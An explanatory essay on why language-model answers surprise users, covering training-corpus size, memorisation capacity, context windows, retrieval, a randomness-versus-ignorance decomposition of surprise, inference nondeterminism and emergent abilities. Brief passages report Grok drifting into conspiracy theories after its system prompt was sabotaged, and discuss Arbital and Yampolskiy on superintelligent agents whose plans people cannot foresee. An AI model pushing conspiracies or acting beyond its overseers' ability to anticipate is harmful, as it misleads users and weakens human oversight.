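# Why AI answers surprise their users: the gap between what a model has read and what people can remember or search

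## What a model draws on and what a person can remember or look up

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People use them to answer questions, summarise documents and write software, and their answers often surprise users. An answer may cite an obscure statute, identify a novel from a muddled description of its plot, or state a false claim in the same tone as the true ones.

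One explanation for users' surprise is that developers train models on far more text than anyone could read. Many models can also search the web while answering, so an answer may rest on material the user has never seen and could not have found in time. How much this explains depends on how much of that text a model can use and how much a person can remember or look up.

### How a model produces an answer

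Developers train a model on a corpus of text and other data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta assembled the corpus for Llama 3, a family of publicly released models. Meta took much of the text from web pages. It filtered out sites with adult content or a lot of personal information, removed duplicate web addresses, documents and lines, and reduced the share of overrepresented subjects such as arts and entertainment. About half of the final mix was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was computer code and 8% was multilingual text. The corpus was therefore a heavily edited selection from the web, and removing repeated lines deleted some good text along with menus and cookie warnings.

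Software then cuts the text into tokens, the units in which a model processes language. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Llama 3 uses a fixed vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. In its developers' sample of English text, tokens averaged 3.94 characters, somewhat less than a word and the space after it.

In training, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a passage. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters. In *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, Janik (2023) writes the outcome as a conditional probability, P(token | preceding text). He points out that this one function has to cover facts as well as grammar, and that the facts may be right or wrong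 because they come from whatever the corpus contained. A later stage of training uses feedback from people to turn this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

To produce an answer, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, a process called sampling. In an invented example, a sentence stops just before the name of Elvis Presley's birthplace, and the model gives Tupelo a probability of 0.9 and Memphis 0.05. If the software always takes the likeliest token, it will write Tupelo every time. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, it will write Memphis about one time in twenty. The same model can therefore give two different answers to the same question, even though its weights haven't changed.

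The text behind a model's answer can come from its training corpus, the current conversation, or a search engine or other tool that it calls while answering. The weights keep only part of the training corpus, while the model has every word of the conversation. Producing content from the weights alone is called recall, and fetching documents while answering is called retrieval.

### The size of the corpus

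Oh and Linzen (2025) write in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that a typical English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while models like Llama 3 train on as many as 15 trillion. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 114,000 years to read 15 trillion words.

The comparison needs a correction because Llama 3's developers count tokens, not words. Their corpus held about 15 trillion tokens, or about 59 trillion characters at 3.94 characters per token. If an English word and its space take up about six characters, that is roughly 10 trillion words, or 75,000 years of unbroken reading. This estimate is rough because code and mathematics do not divide into words the way prose does. Someone who read two hours a day for 70 years, a more realistic pace, would get through about 770 million words,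 so it would take some 13,000 such readers to cover the corpus once between them. The correction lowers the word count by about a third, which matters very little next to a gap of that size.

Llama 2, the previous generation, had a corpus of only 1.8 trillion tokens, but several developers have since reported corpora about as large as Llama 3's or larger. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's larger model, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports 17.5 trillion for its model's main training stage. These figures are only roughly comparable because tokenizers divide text differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens for a model with extra emphasis on Korean, but its tokens can span several words, and the tokenizers of comparable models would count the same text as more than 15 trillion.

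For the most part, a model doesn't need far more language than a child does if the aim is only to learn the language. Oh and Linzen describe a yearly competition, the BabyLM Challenge, in which teams train models on 100 million words or fewer, and these models still learn robust generalisations about language. Consistent with this, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimate in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* that an average English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language itself, nearly all of it word meanings and almost none of it syntax. Much of the rest of a 10-trillion-word corpus presumably supplies facts, names, and set phrases from dialects and trades that any one reader would never come across.

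### What the weights keep

A model's weights are a compressed record of its training corpus, far smaller than the text itself, so the model does not have access to everything in that corpus. Researchers have tried to measure how much the weights can hold.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model has stored by how well it compresses data. With the model's help, a string to which it assigns probability p can be written in −log₂ p bits. If the model gives a random 64-bit string a probability of 1/16, the string takes only 4 bits to write, so the model must be storing the other 60 bits of information. With ordinary text, this measure would count general learning as well as memorisation, because a model can complete a sum either by having stored it or by having learned to add. The researchers therefore trained small models on purely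 random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so any saving has to come from memorisation. As they added more strings, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

Other estimates are lower. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) finds about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, each shown to the model 1,000 times, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these two results into a range of 2 to 4. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which adapts the random-data method to a different family of small models, finds only 0.78. The table applies each figure to the largest Llama 3 model and compares the result with a 59-terabyte corpus (at one byte per character).

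| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity of 405 billion parameters | Corpus is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 182 gigabytes | about 320 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | 2 | 101 gigabytes | about 580 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 40 gigabytes | about 1,500 |

These numbers stretch small experiments a very long way. The models in Morris and colleagues' main set of capacity measurements had at most about 7 million parameters, nearly 60,000 times fewer than the model in the table. English is also redundant, so a good compression program could shrink the corpus severalfold without losing anything. Yet even a tenfold shrinkage would leave it some 30 times too big for the most generous estimate. (Morris and colleagues themselves put 15 trillion tokens at around 7 terabytes, which must be a slip: merely numbering each token within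 a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, and that already makes 32 terabytes.)

A model does not retain a random sample of its training text. *Physics of Language Models* predicts that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than its estimate for English Wikipedia and textbooks together. That assumes enough training on each fact, but a real corpus repeats famous facts thousands of times and may contain an obscure one only twice. However, Oh and Linzen cite work in which models memorised an example after a few exposures, and other work that extracted long passages from models word for word. Repetition helps, but it does not fully determine which details a model retains, and users have no list of those details.

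A comparison of DeepSeek's two models suggests that a model can't always draw on the text it was trained on. Both trained on nearly the same amount of text, 32 trillion tokens for the smaller and 33 trillion for the larger, but the smaller has 284 billion parameters and the larger 1.6 trillion. The smaller model scores lower on tests of knowledge, which the developers attribute to its size. On reasoning tasks, it does about as well as the larger one when it can work through the problem at greater length.

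A model keeps sampling even when its weights have lost a detail. There is always a next token to pick, so when the right name is gone, the model still produces a plausible one. A false statement presented as fact in this way is called a fabrication or, more often, a hallucination.

### Text in the conversation and text from a search

A model can use text in the current conversation directly, without first compressing it into its weights. It computes each new token from all the preceding text, up to a limit called the context window. Llama 3's window was 128,000 tokens in 2024, and by 2026 a million was common among leading models. DeepSeek-V4 has a window of that size, Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced it for those two models, and the developer page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which a user can fill 922,000.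 At Llama 3's ratio of words to tokens, that is about 600,000 words, or roughly 40 hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

A person who had just spent those 40 hours would remember the gist and a few scenes. Oh and Linzen describe comparisons between models and human readers on texts with repeated passages. The models gave the repeated words probabilities near one, while the readers could not predict them nearly as well. Oh and Linzen call the models' short-term memory near-perfect.

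A model doesn't make good use of everything in its context window. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*, a model's performance gets worse as it has more information to process, which researchers call context rot. Janik found something similar on a small scale in an older model with about 6 billion parameters. He gave the model a list of simple facts (Paul has a guitar, Ann has a bike), then some filler, then a question about one person. The model did best on facts from the beginning and end of the list, as people do with lists of words. Adding more facts about the same people before the question harmed recall much more than adding meaningless filler of similar length. Training may be part of the reason, since about 97% of AliceAI-Foundation's training tokens came in stretches of roughly 8,000 tokens, and only the rest in longer ones.

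In retrieval, the model writes a query, separate software runs it, and the text that comes back goes into the context window, where it is available in full like anything the user typed. This matters most for recent events, because the weights contain nothing from after the training cutoff, which OpenAI gives as 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. An answer may therefore rest on a page that did not exist when the developers trained the model. Retrieval brings in only a few documents, and the query and the search engine's ranking determine which ones.

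### What a person can hold

Estimates of human memory in bits are much shakier than those for models, because researchers can't train a person from scratch on random strings until their memory is full. The best-known estimates, from the psychologist Thomas Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), are around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. He based them on measured rates at which people take in and lose information, and on how much people would need to have stored to perform as they do on memory tasks.

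Merkle (1988) explains the first method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words and music. Minutes or days later, they took true-or-false or multiple-choice tests that could detect even a vague memory. Landauer compared their scores with those of people who had not seen the material to subtract lucky guesses, then divided the remainder by the time spent on the material. The result was about two bits a second for every kind of material. Merkle thinks the lifetime total is probably right only to within a factor of ten.

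The capacities in the table are 300 to 1,500 times larger than Landauer's estimate of a billion bits, but there are serious objections to taking that estimate at face value. It leaves out skills, such as riding a bicycle. Mollica and Piantadosi note that it drew a detailed critique, to which Landauer replied. They also mention an upper bound of about 10 trillion bits, based on the number of synapses in the cortex. If people could use that much, a human brain would hold more than the largest Llama 3 model.

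A person may never take in enough information to fill the capacity that the synapse figure implies. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) reviews measurements from most of a century and finds that human behaviour, from perception to action, runs at about 10 bits a second. In Twenty Questions, for example, a player who can settle on one of a million things within a few seconds has produced 20 bits in that time. The measurements concern behaviour, not storage, but if we assume that learning from text has a similar speed limit, 80 years of waking life would bring in about 17 billion bits, well short of even the lowest capacity in the table.

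For knowledge that people get from text, the model is very likely ahead by a factor of roughly twenty to a thousand. But people know more about their own family, workplace and street, which make up much of what they remember. Nobody ever wrote most of this down, so a model learns about it only if the user types it in.

### Why a search engine does not close the gap

People can look up what they don't remember, and the web holds far more information than any model's weights. But a search engine returns documents that fit the query, and people can only include in a query what they already suspect is relevant.

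Suppose someone squeezes limes for drinks on a sunny afternoon and finds blisters on their hands a day or two later. Lime juice on the skin followed by sunlight can cause this reaction, which doctors call phytophotodermatitis. Anyone who types "lime juice sun blisters" will find it at once, because search engines no longer depend on the exact technical term, but they have to think of the limes first. Someone who has forgotten the limes types "blisters on hands" and gets accurate but unhelpful pages on eczema, burns and friction. They would have to read those pages, rule out each cause and search again, with nothing in the results to point them to limes.

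A conversation with a model can go differently, because the user may mention the party, the drinks and the weather in passing, without having picked out any of them as the cause. Those details are all in the context window, and the weights may hold the link between citrus, sun and blisters. If the model can also search, it can use that link to search for the medical term instead of the symptom. If the model did not retain the link from training, its query will be no better than the user's, and the search will return the same pages on eczema.

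## What makes an answer unpredictable, and to whom

An answer is unpredictable to someone if, given what they know, they would have thought it improbable beforehand. The same answer can therefore be predictable to one user of a model and not to another. A dermatologist who hears about blisters after an afternoon of squeezing limes will expect the answer "phytophotodermatitis", while most other people have never come across the word.

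Information theory measures surprise in bits. If an observer assigned probability q to an answer, their surprise when it appears is −log₂ q bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8, and 0 bits for a probability of 1.

### Randomness and ignorance

Because of sampling, a model may answer the same question differently each time, so we need an average. Let p be the probabilities with which the model gives each possible answer, and let q be the probabilities that the user expects. The user's average surprise then splits into two parts:

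H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

- H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) is the average surprise itself, or cross-entropy.
- H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) is the entropy, the average surprise of someone who knows the model's probabilities exactly and still can't tell which answer will come up this time. It measures the model's own randomness.
- KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra surprise that comes from expecting q when the true probabilities are p. It measures the user's ignorance, and it is zero only when their expectations match the model's probabilities.

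Suppose a user asks a model why a small town closed its bridge in 1911. The user grew up hearing that the bridge burned down, but the model's training data included a report by the county engineer, who blamed a flood.

| Answer | Model's probability | What the user expects | What the user expects after reading the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Fire | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Ship collision | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

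The model answers "flood" 70% of the time, which surprises the user by 3.32 bits. It answers "fire" 20% of the time, for a surprise of 0.32 bits, and "ship collision" 10% of the time, for a surprise of 3.32 bits. The weighted average is 2.72 bits, of which 1.16 come from the model's randomness and 1.57 from the user's ignorance (the parts add up to 2.73 because of rounding).

If the user then reads the engineer's report, they will expect the answer to be the flood, but they can't be certain because they can't tell whether the model retained the report or will repeat the local story. Their average surprise falls to 1.20 bits, of which only 0.04 comes from ignorance. Nearly all of their ignorance came from not having read one document. The other 1.16 bits come from randomness, which no amount of reading would remove.

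A user can be ignorant by knowing nothing about a subject or by believing something false. A user who had never heard of the bridge and gave each answer one chance in three would have had an average surprise of 1.58 bits. The user in the example did much worse because they were confident of a false answer. The report reduced their average surprise by 1.53 bits, of which about 1.14 came from correcting their mistake and only 0.39 from knowing more than someone guessing blindly.

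To apply the formula to a real model, researchers have to decide what counts as one answer. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token continuations, and nobody has expectations about each of those. Researchers can instead estimate p by asking the model the same question many times, grouping the answers by what they claim, and counting the answers in each group. To get q, they have to ask people what they expect before showing them any answers.

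The formula also breaks down when the model sometimes writes an answer the user hasn't thought of. If q is zero for that answer, the average surprise is infinite. A sensible user reserves some probability for "something I haven't thought of". For someone who has forgotten the limes, the right diagnosis shares that probability with everything else missing from their list.

### Surprises that a missing document does not explain

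One way to separate the sources of surprise is to ask what information would have removed each one. In the bridge example, most of that information was in a report. The missing information in sampling is a number called the seed, which a pseudo-random number generator turns into the random-looking sequence that software uses to draw tokens. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the output is a fixed function of its inputs once someone fixes the generator's state, the weights, the context, the sampling settings and the numerical details of the computation. Anyone who had all of these could run the model beforehand and know the answer, so for them H(p) would be zero. The bridge example took p to be the probabilities before anyone fixes a seed, which suits ordinary users because they never see one.

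Changing a single token can have large effects when a model takes actions as well as writing text. Hydari and Iqbal use the example of a customer-support agent, a program in which a model can look up accounts and issue refunds. Given the same message, the agent may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account first in another, and recommend passing the case to a person in a third. Fixing the seed wouldn't make such an agent repeatable, because databases and web pages change between runs.

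Users of some models can turn sampling off by setting a control called the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, but the answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes this mainly to changes in the number of users' requests that a server processes together in a batch, rather than to the common explanation that the many processors working on an answer finish their parts of the calculation in an unpredictable order. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition matters. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ rounds to 10²⁰, and subtracting 10²⁰ then leaves 0, while doing the subtraction first leaves 0.1. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. This shifts the model's scores very slightly, which is enough to change the choice when two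 tokens are almost tied.

Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a model called Qwen3-235B and received 80 different answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens, according to the blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. Someone who could see every request reaching the server could in principle reproduce each answer. The lab therefore describes the server as deterministic but its results as non-deterministic for any individual user, who doesn't know what everyone else is asking. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

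Engineers can remove this variation if they accept slower answers. Thinking Machines Lab's fix slowed its system by 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with a later version, which also works with sampling on if the user supplies a seed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from such results that nothing fundamental prevents exact repetition. But a repeatable model can still be unpredictable. If we turned off sampling in the bridge example, the model would give the flood as the cause every time, and the user's surprise would rise from 2.72 bits to 3.32, all of it due to the user's ignorance.

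Changing the wording of a question changes the probabilities of the model's possible answers, and users are not very good at guessing how. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, would answer altered versions of questions. They were right 61% of the time, but only 36% when the alteration reversed an assumption built into the question, which is worse than tossing a coin if the answers are yes or no. Reading the model's explanations raised their overall accuracy only to 63%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

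Under the formula, extra confidence with almost no extra accuracy increases average surprise. Someone who is right 63% of the time on yes-or-no questions and always claims to be 60% sure has an average surprise of 0.95 bits. If they always claim to be 90% sure, it rises to 1.32 bits, more than the 1 bit they would get by always claiming to be 50% sure.

Some of the text that affects an answer is hidden from the user. Developers usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's first message. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which routinely drifted into conspiracy theories about South Africa after someone sabotaged its system prompt. A system prompt is short, though, and the developer could publish it. CSET also describes how two stages of later training combined in April 2026 to leave OpenAI's GPT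 models strangely obsessed with goblins. Reading the web pages in the training corpus would hardly have prepared a user for that, since the habit came from the training procedure.

### Opponents that out-reason the observer

Reasoning can also make an agent unpredictable without any hidden text. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge recalled trying to write a story about something like an amplified human mind. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital, a website where the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about advanced AI, has a page called *Vinge's Principle* that states the problem more generally. In domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess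 champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by copying it.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. Anyone who could predict them could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

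This proof assumes that predicting a decision takes as much intelligence as making it. A reader's comment on the Arbital page points out that a patient person could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves by doing its calculations on paper, though this would take impossibly long. The page allows for this, because it says only that programmers give up their ability to predict the moves without a machine's help. So the principle is about what people can foresee with the time and tools they have, and it doesn't show that prediction is impossible in itself.

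In chess, the observer and the machine see the same board and know the same rules, so a surprising move doesn't come from a document the observer hasn't read. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* (the term means that people can't anticipate all of an agent's options) points out that a program may surprise people even if it is less capable than a person overall, because it searches possibilities that they find hard to explore.

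The same page describes a strong form, in which the agent wins by using facts that people don't know, and people wouldn't recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house might see the sense in running river water over its surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them without the physics behind it. This resembles the gap between a model's corpus and a user's knowledge, except that supplying the missing document doesn't help someone who lacks the background to understand it. A user facing an answer from an unfamiliar science could likewise need years of study to close the gap.

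### The argument from missing material

The size of the training corpus suggests a simple argument that users can't foresee what a model will answer:

1. Answers depend on material that the user lacks.
2. Users can foresee answers only from what they know.
3. Therefore, users cannot foresee the answers.

A model may not retain a text it was trained on, because its weights can hold only a small part of the corpus. This is a problem for the claim that answers depend on material the user lacks, since the model may lack it too. If a model trained on the engineer's report and retained none of it, it would make up a cause for the bridge's closure, and reading the report would make a user worse at predicting the model's answers.

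Suppose a question asks for a year, and the model has lost the detail and picks evenly among ten plausible years. A user who doesn't know the answer and gives each year the same chance has an average surprise of 3.32 bits, all of it due to the model's randomness. If the user looks up the right year and gives it a probability of 0.91, leaving 0.01 for each of the others, their average surprise rises to 5.99 bits. Researchers could use this effect to test what a model has retained. If people predict its answers better after reading a source, the model probably retained that source or others that agree with it, and if they predict them worse, it probably didn't.

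Users can also learn the same answer from a different source. A model may have picked up from toxicology papers that mixing bleach with ammonia gives off poisonous gas, while the user knows it from the label on the bottle. The claim that users lack material the model has holds best for retrieval, since a page the model has just fetched is in its context window in full. But this gap is also the easiest to close, at least when the chatbot shows its sources, because the user can open the same page.

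The claim that people foresee answers only from what they know is harder to deny. But what they know often lets them foresee the kind of answer without its content. Someone who asks when an obscure composer was born expects a date, probably in a particular century, without knowing which date. In the bridge example, all three answers name an accident. If the user is sure that the answer will name one, all 2.72 bits of surprise come from which accident it names.

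*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) formalizes this idea by treating a model as a function that takes an input and a source of randomness and returns an output. A "behaviour" is a simpler function that takes the same input and predicts only some feature of the output, such as whether a picture will contain a dog or whether a text will get stuck repeating itself. The paper measures how good a behaviour is by its mutual information with the output, which is the number of bits of uncertainty about the output that it removes.

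If a model's output involves no randomness, the best predictor by this measure is an exact copy of the model. Working through Deep Blue's calculations on paper is the same kind of prediction. Holtzman and colleagues call such a copy degenerate because it explains nothing, so they also want a behaviour to have a short description, which lets people predict a good deal from a simple rule.

People who disagree about how far prediction can reach mostly agree that some things about a system can be predicted even when its specific actions can't. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* argues that as a chess program improves, observers become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. He also quotes a reply to Vinge by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected economic rationality to make some behaviour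 of competing superintelligent agents predictable. Similarly, developers can forecast a larger model's average error without knowing which abilities will appear abruptly.

The value of predicting the kind of answer depends on what the user needs to know. A company that wants its chatbot not to insult customers cares about the kind of answer and can tolerate any number of surprises in the wording. Someone with blisters isn't helped by predicting that the answer will name a skin condition, because they need to know which one. Predictions about the kind of answer can also fail, as Grok's users found when ordinary questions led to conspiracy theories.

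A narrower version of the argument holds. When an answer relies on material that the model retained or retrieved and that the user can't get any other way, the user can't predict its content, though they can often predict what kind of answer it will be. This conclusion is modest, because a user who could predict the content would have had no reason to ask. It is much like Vinge's Principle, but about knowledge instead of skill.

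### Dice, encyclopaedias, chess engines and diaries

We can test this definition of unpredictability on cases simpler than a language model. In each row of the table, the observer gives every possible outcome the same probability. The loaded die shows a six half the time. RandomBlue, from Arbital's discussion of Deep Blue, is an imaginary player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities the observer would give to Deep Blue's moves.

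| What the observer predicts | Average surprise (bits) | Randomness | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A throw of a fair die | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0 |
| A throw of a loaded die that they think is fair | 2.58 | 2.16 | 0.42 |
| Which of eight decades an encyclopaedia gives for a town's founding | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Deep Blue's choice among 20 legal moves, if it always plays the same move in a given position | 4.32 | 0 | 4.32 |
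| RandomBlue's choice among the same 20 moves | 4.32 | 4.32 | 0 |
| Which of twelve months a model names after training on their diaries | 3.58 | 0 | 3.58 |

The two dice surprise the observer equally on average, so the observer can't tell the cause from the amount of surprise. To find the cause, they have to keep throwing and count the sixes, which they can do without knowing how the die was made. Similarly, people who use a chatbot every day get better at predicting its answers without reading anything it was trained on.

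A large gap in knowledge between a source and its reader is not alarming in itself. An encyclopaedia is unpredictable by the definition, since a reader who doesn't know when a town was founded can't predict the date in its entry. This doesn't worry readers, because they know what kind of information they will find, the entry is the same each time they open it, and an editor has usually checked it. The worry about AI models has more to do with answers that are of an unexpected kind, that vary, or that nobody has checked.

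Deep Blue and RandomBlue show a limit of the formula. An observer has the same expectations about each one's next move, and the same average surprise, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Arbital attributes this to the observer's lack of logical omniscience, meaning that people can't work out everything that follows from what they already believe. When Deep Blue plays an unexpected move, it has probably seen something the observer missed, so the observer expects the rest of the game to go worse for them, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

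Users of a language model often don't know which of these players they are facing. When an answer contains an unexpected name, the model may have recalled a name the user has never heard of, or it may have made one up. The formula gives both the same number of bits, so the user needs other evidence to decide whether to think better or worse of the answer.

Forgotten diaries are a test case for what it means for a user to "lack" material. Suppose someone wrote 300 words a day for 30 years, about 3.3 million words in total, and has forgotten most of them. Suppose also that a model was trained only on these diaries, though in practice so small a corpus would make a very poor model. If the model retained the right page, it can name the month in which the writer first visited Lisbon, and the writer may predict its answer no better than someone guessing blindly.

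The diaries are a small collection and the user has seen all of it, so forgetting is enough to produce the gap. The material that a user lacks therefore has to include whatever they can't recall when they ask, even if they once read or wrote it. The same happens on a smaller scale to the readers Oh and Linzen describe, who can't predict a repeated passage nearly as well as a model can. But the writer could reread all the diaries in about 220 hours, while reading a training corpus like Llama 3's would take tens of thousands of years.

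## How well developers and users foresee what a model will do

A model's developers are much better placed than its users to predict what it will do. They can search the training corpus, inspect the weights, and run the model thousands of times before releasing it. They can predict its average performance well, often before training it, but still fail to predict particular abilities. This suggests that lack of access to the training documents is not the main source of surprise.

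### A predictable average

Developers track a model's progress with the loss, which is the average surprise of the next token in a text, measured by the probability the model gave it. The formula is the cross-entropy from the bridge example, with the text's tokens as the outcomes and the model's probabilities in place of the observer's.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how predictably the loss falls as developers add parameters, training data and computation. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results lie close to a straight line over several orders of magnitude, a relationship researchers call a scaling law. All three have to grow together, because a shortage of one limits the benefit of the others. The loss can never reach zero, because text is partly random and even a perfect model could not predict all of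 it.

This regularity lets developers forecast a model's loss before they train it. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023), OpenAI predicted a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance by extrapolating from small models that together used about 0.1% of the resources the final model needed.

Particular abilities improved much less regularly with size in the models that Ganguli and colleagues studied. Members of OpenAI's GPT-3 family (2020) with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the model with 13 billion got 8% right and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models behaved similarly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, when guessing scores 25%, and the full model with 280 billion scored 60%.

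Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's skill at a specific task to predicting the weather on a given day, which is harder than predicting a seasonal average. Addition, for example, makes up a tiny part of the text that the loss averages over, so a model can go from useless to good at it without a visible bend in the loss curve.

### Whether the jumps are real

Researchers began calling such abilities "emergent". Wei and colleagues (2022) listed 137 examples and gave the definition that most later work uses, which is that smaller models lack the ability, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

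Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blame the scoring. Their argument starts from a smooth scaling law, in which a model with N parameters has a loss of (N/c)^α per token, where c is a constant and α is negative. The probability that the model gets one token right is then

P(token right) = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. But a test of addition usually gives a point only if every digit is right. If the answer has L tokens, and the model's chances on each are independent, then

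P(answer right) ≈ P(token right)^L.

A model that gets each token right half the time will get a five-token answer right 3% of the time. At 90% per token it gets 59% of the answers right, and at 99% it gets 95%. Steady improvement per token therefore looks like a long period of almost no progress followed by a sudden jump in correct answers.

The GPT-3 figures fit this fairly well. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, a score of 8% means the model got about 43% of digits right, and a score of 80% means about 93%. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the score for whole answers rose tenfold, while the estimated share of correct digits only a little more than doubled. A model that scored below 1% could still have got up to 21% of digits right, about twice what guessing would give.

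Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models by rescoring the models' existing answers. Under token edit distance, a metric that gives partial credit by counting the tokens that must change to make an answer correct, performance on multiplication and addition improved smoothly with model size. They also asked the small models many more questions, since 100 questions are too few to distinguish 0.1% accuracy from zero, and found that even the smallest did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of some 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics, both of which score an answer as entirely right or entirely wrong.

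Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute, object that token edit distance is a strange way to measure arithmetic. A model that gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487, instead of 9724, is wrong by only one token but by 7,000 in value. They also think Schaeffer and colleagues set the threshold for emergence too high in the BIG-Bench analysis. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have an emergence score of 8.5 (the gap between the best and worst scores, divided by the median step from one model to the next), far below the threshold of 100.

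The complaint about edit distance is reasonable, but it cuts in an awkward direction. It shows that a smooth metric may not measure what a user cares about, which is a correct sum. It doesn't show that anything in the model changed abruptly. Better evidence for abrupt change comes from jumps that survive a smooth metric, and there are several:

- Wei and colleagues found sharp jumps even with partial credit on a few tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English.
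- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and recorded the probability they gave to the correct choice on MMLU and a similar Chinese test. Performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value, then took off, whichever metric the researchers used.
- Gu and colleagues (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, mixed made-up biographies into a large body of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, the model memorised practically none of them, even after thousands of exposures to each fact. The transition also appeared in the loss itself.

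Gu and colleagues' result implies that a developer could search the training corpus, find a fact repeated thousands of times, and still be wrong to expect the model to know it, because retention also depends on the model's size and on how much of the corpus is similar material.

### Jumps by chance

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that draws on both camps. A model's weights start as random numbers that depend on a seed. Developers usually train one large model of each size because of the cost, so they see the result of only one seed. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of seeds at each size, on sums of up to 35 digits, and tested them on sums of 40 digits.

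At many sizes, some models had learned a method that worked on the longer sums, while others with the same design and data had not, and few landed in between. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually, but the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success. A developer who trains one model at each size would see roughly that sudden switch, though performance could rise smoothly or abruptly depending on the random seed.

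The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of loss, so the scoring alone did not create them. No model below a certain size succeeded, but that threshold was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Training 80 such models from scratch would have cost too much, so they scrambled the model's last layer with 80 different seeds and resumed training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mix, one group of models scored near zero because it never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the rest did at least as well as guessing. When the model had 1.5 billion parameters, all 80 versions learned the format. This setup still differs greatly from the training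 of a leading model, and learning a format is a modest ability.

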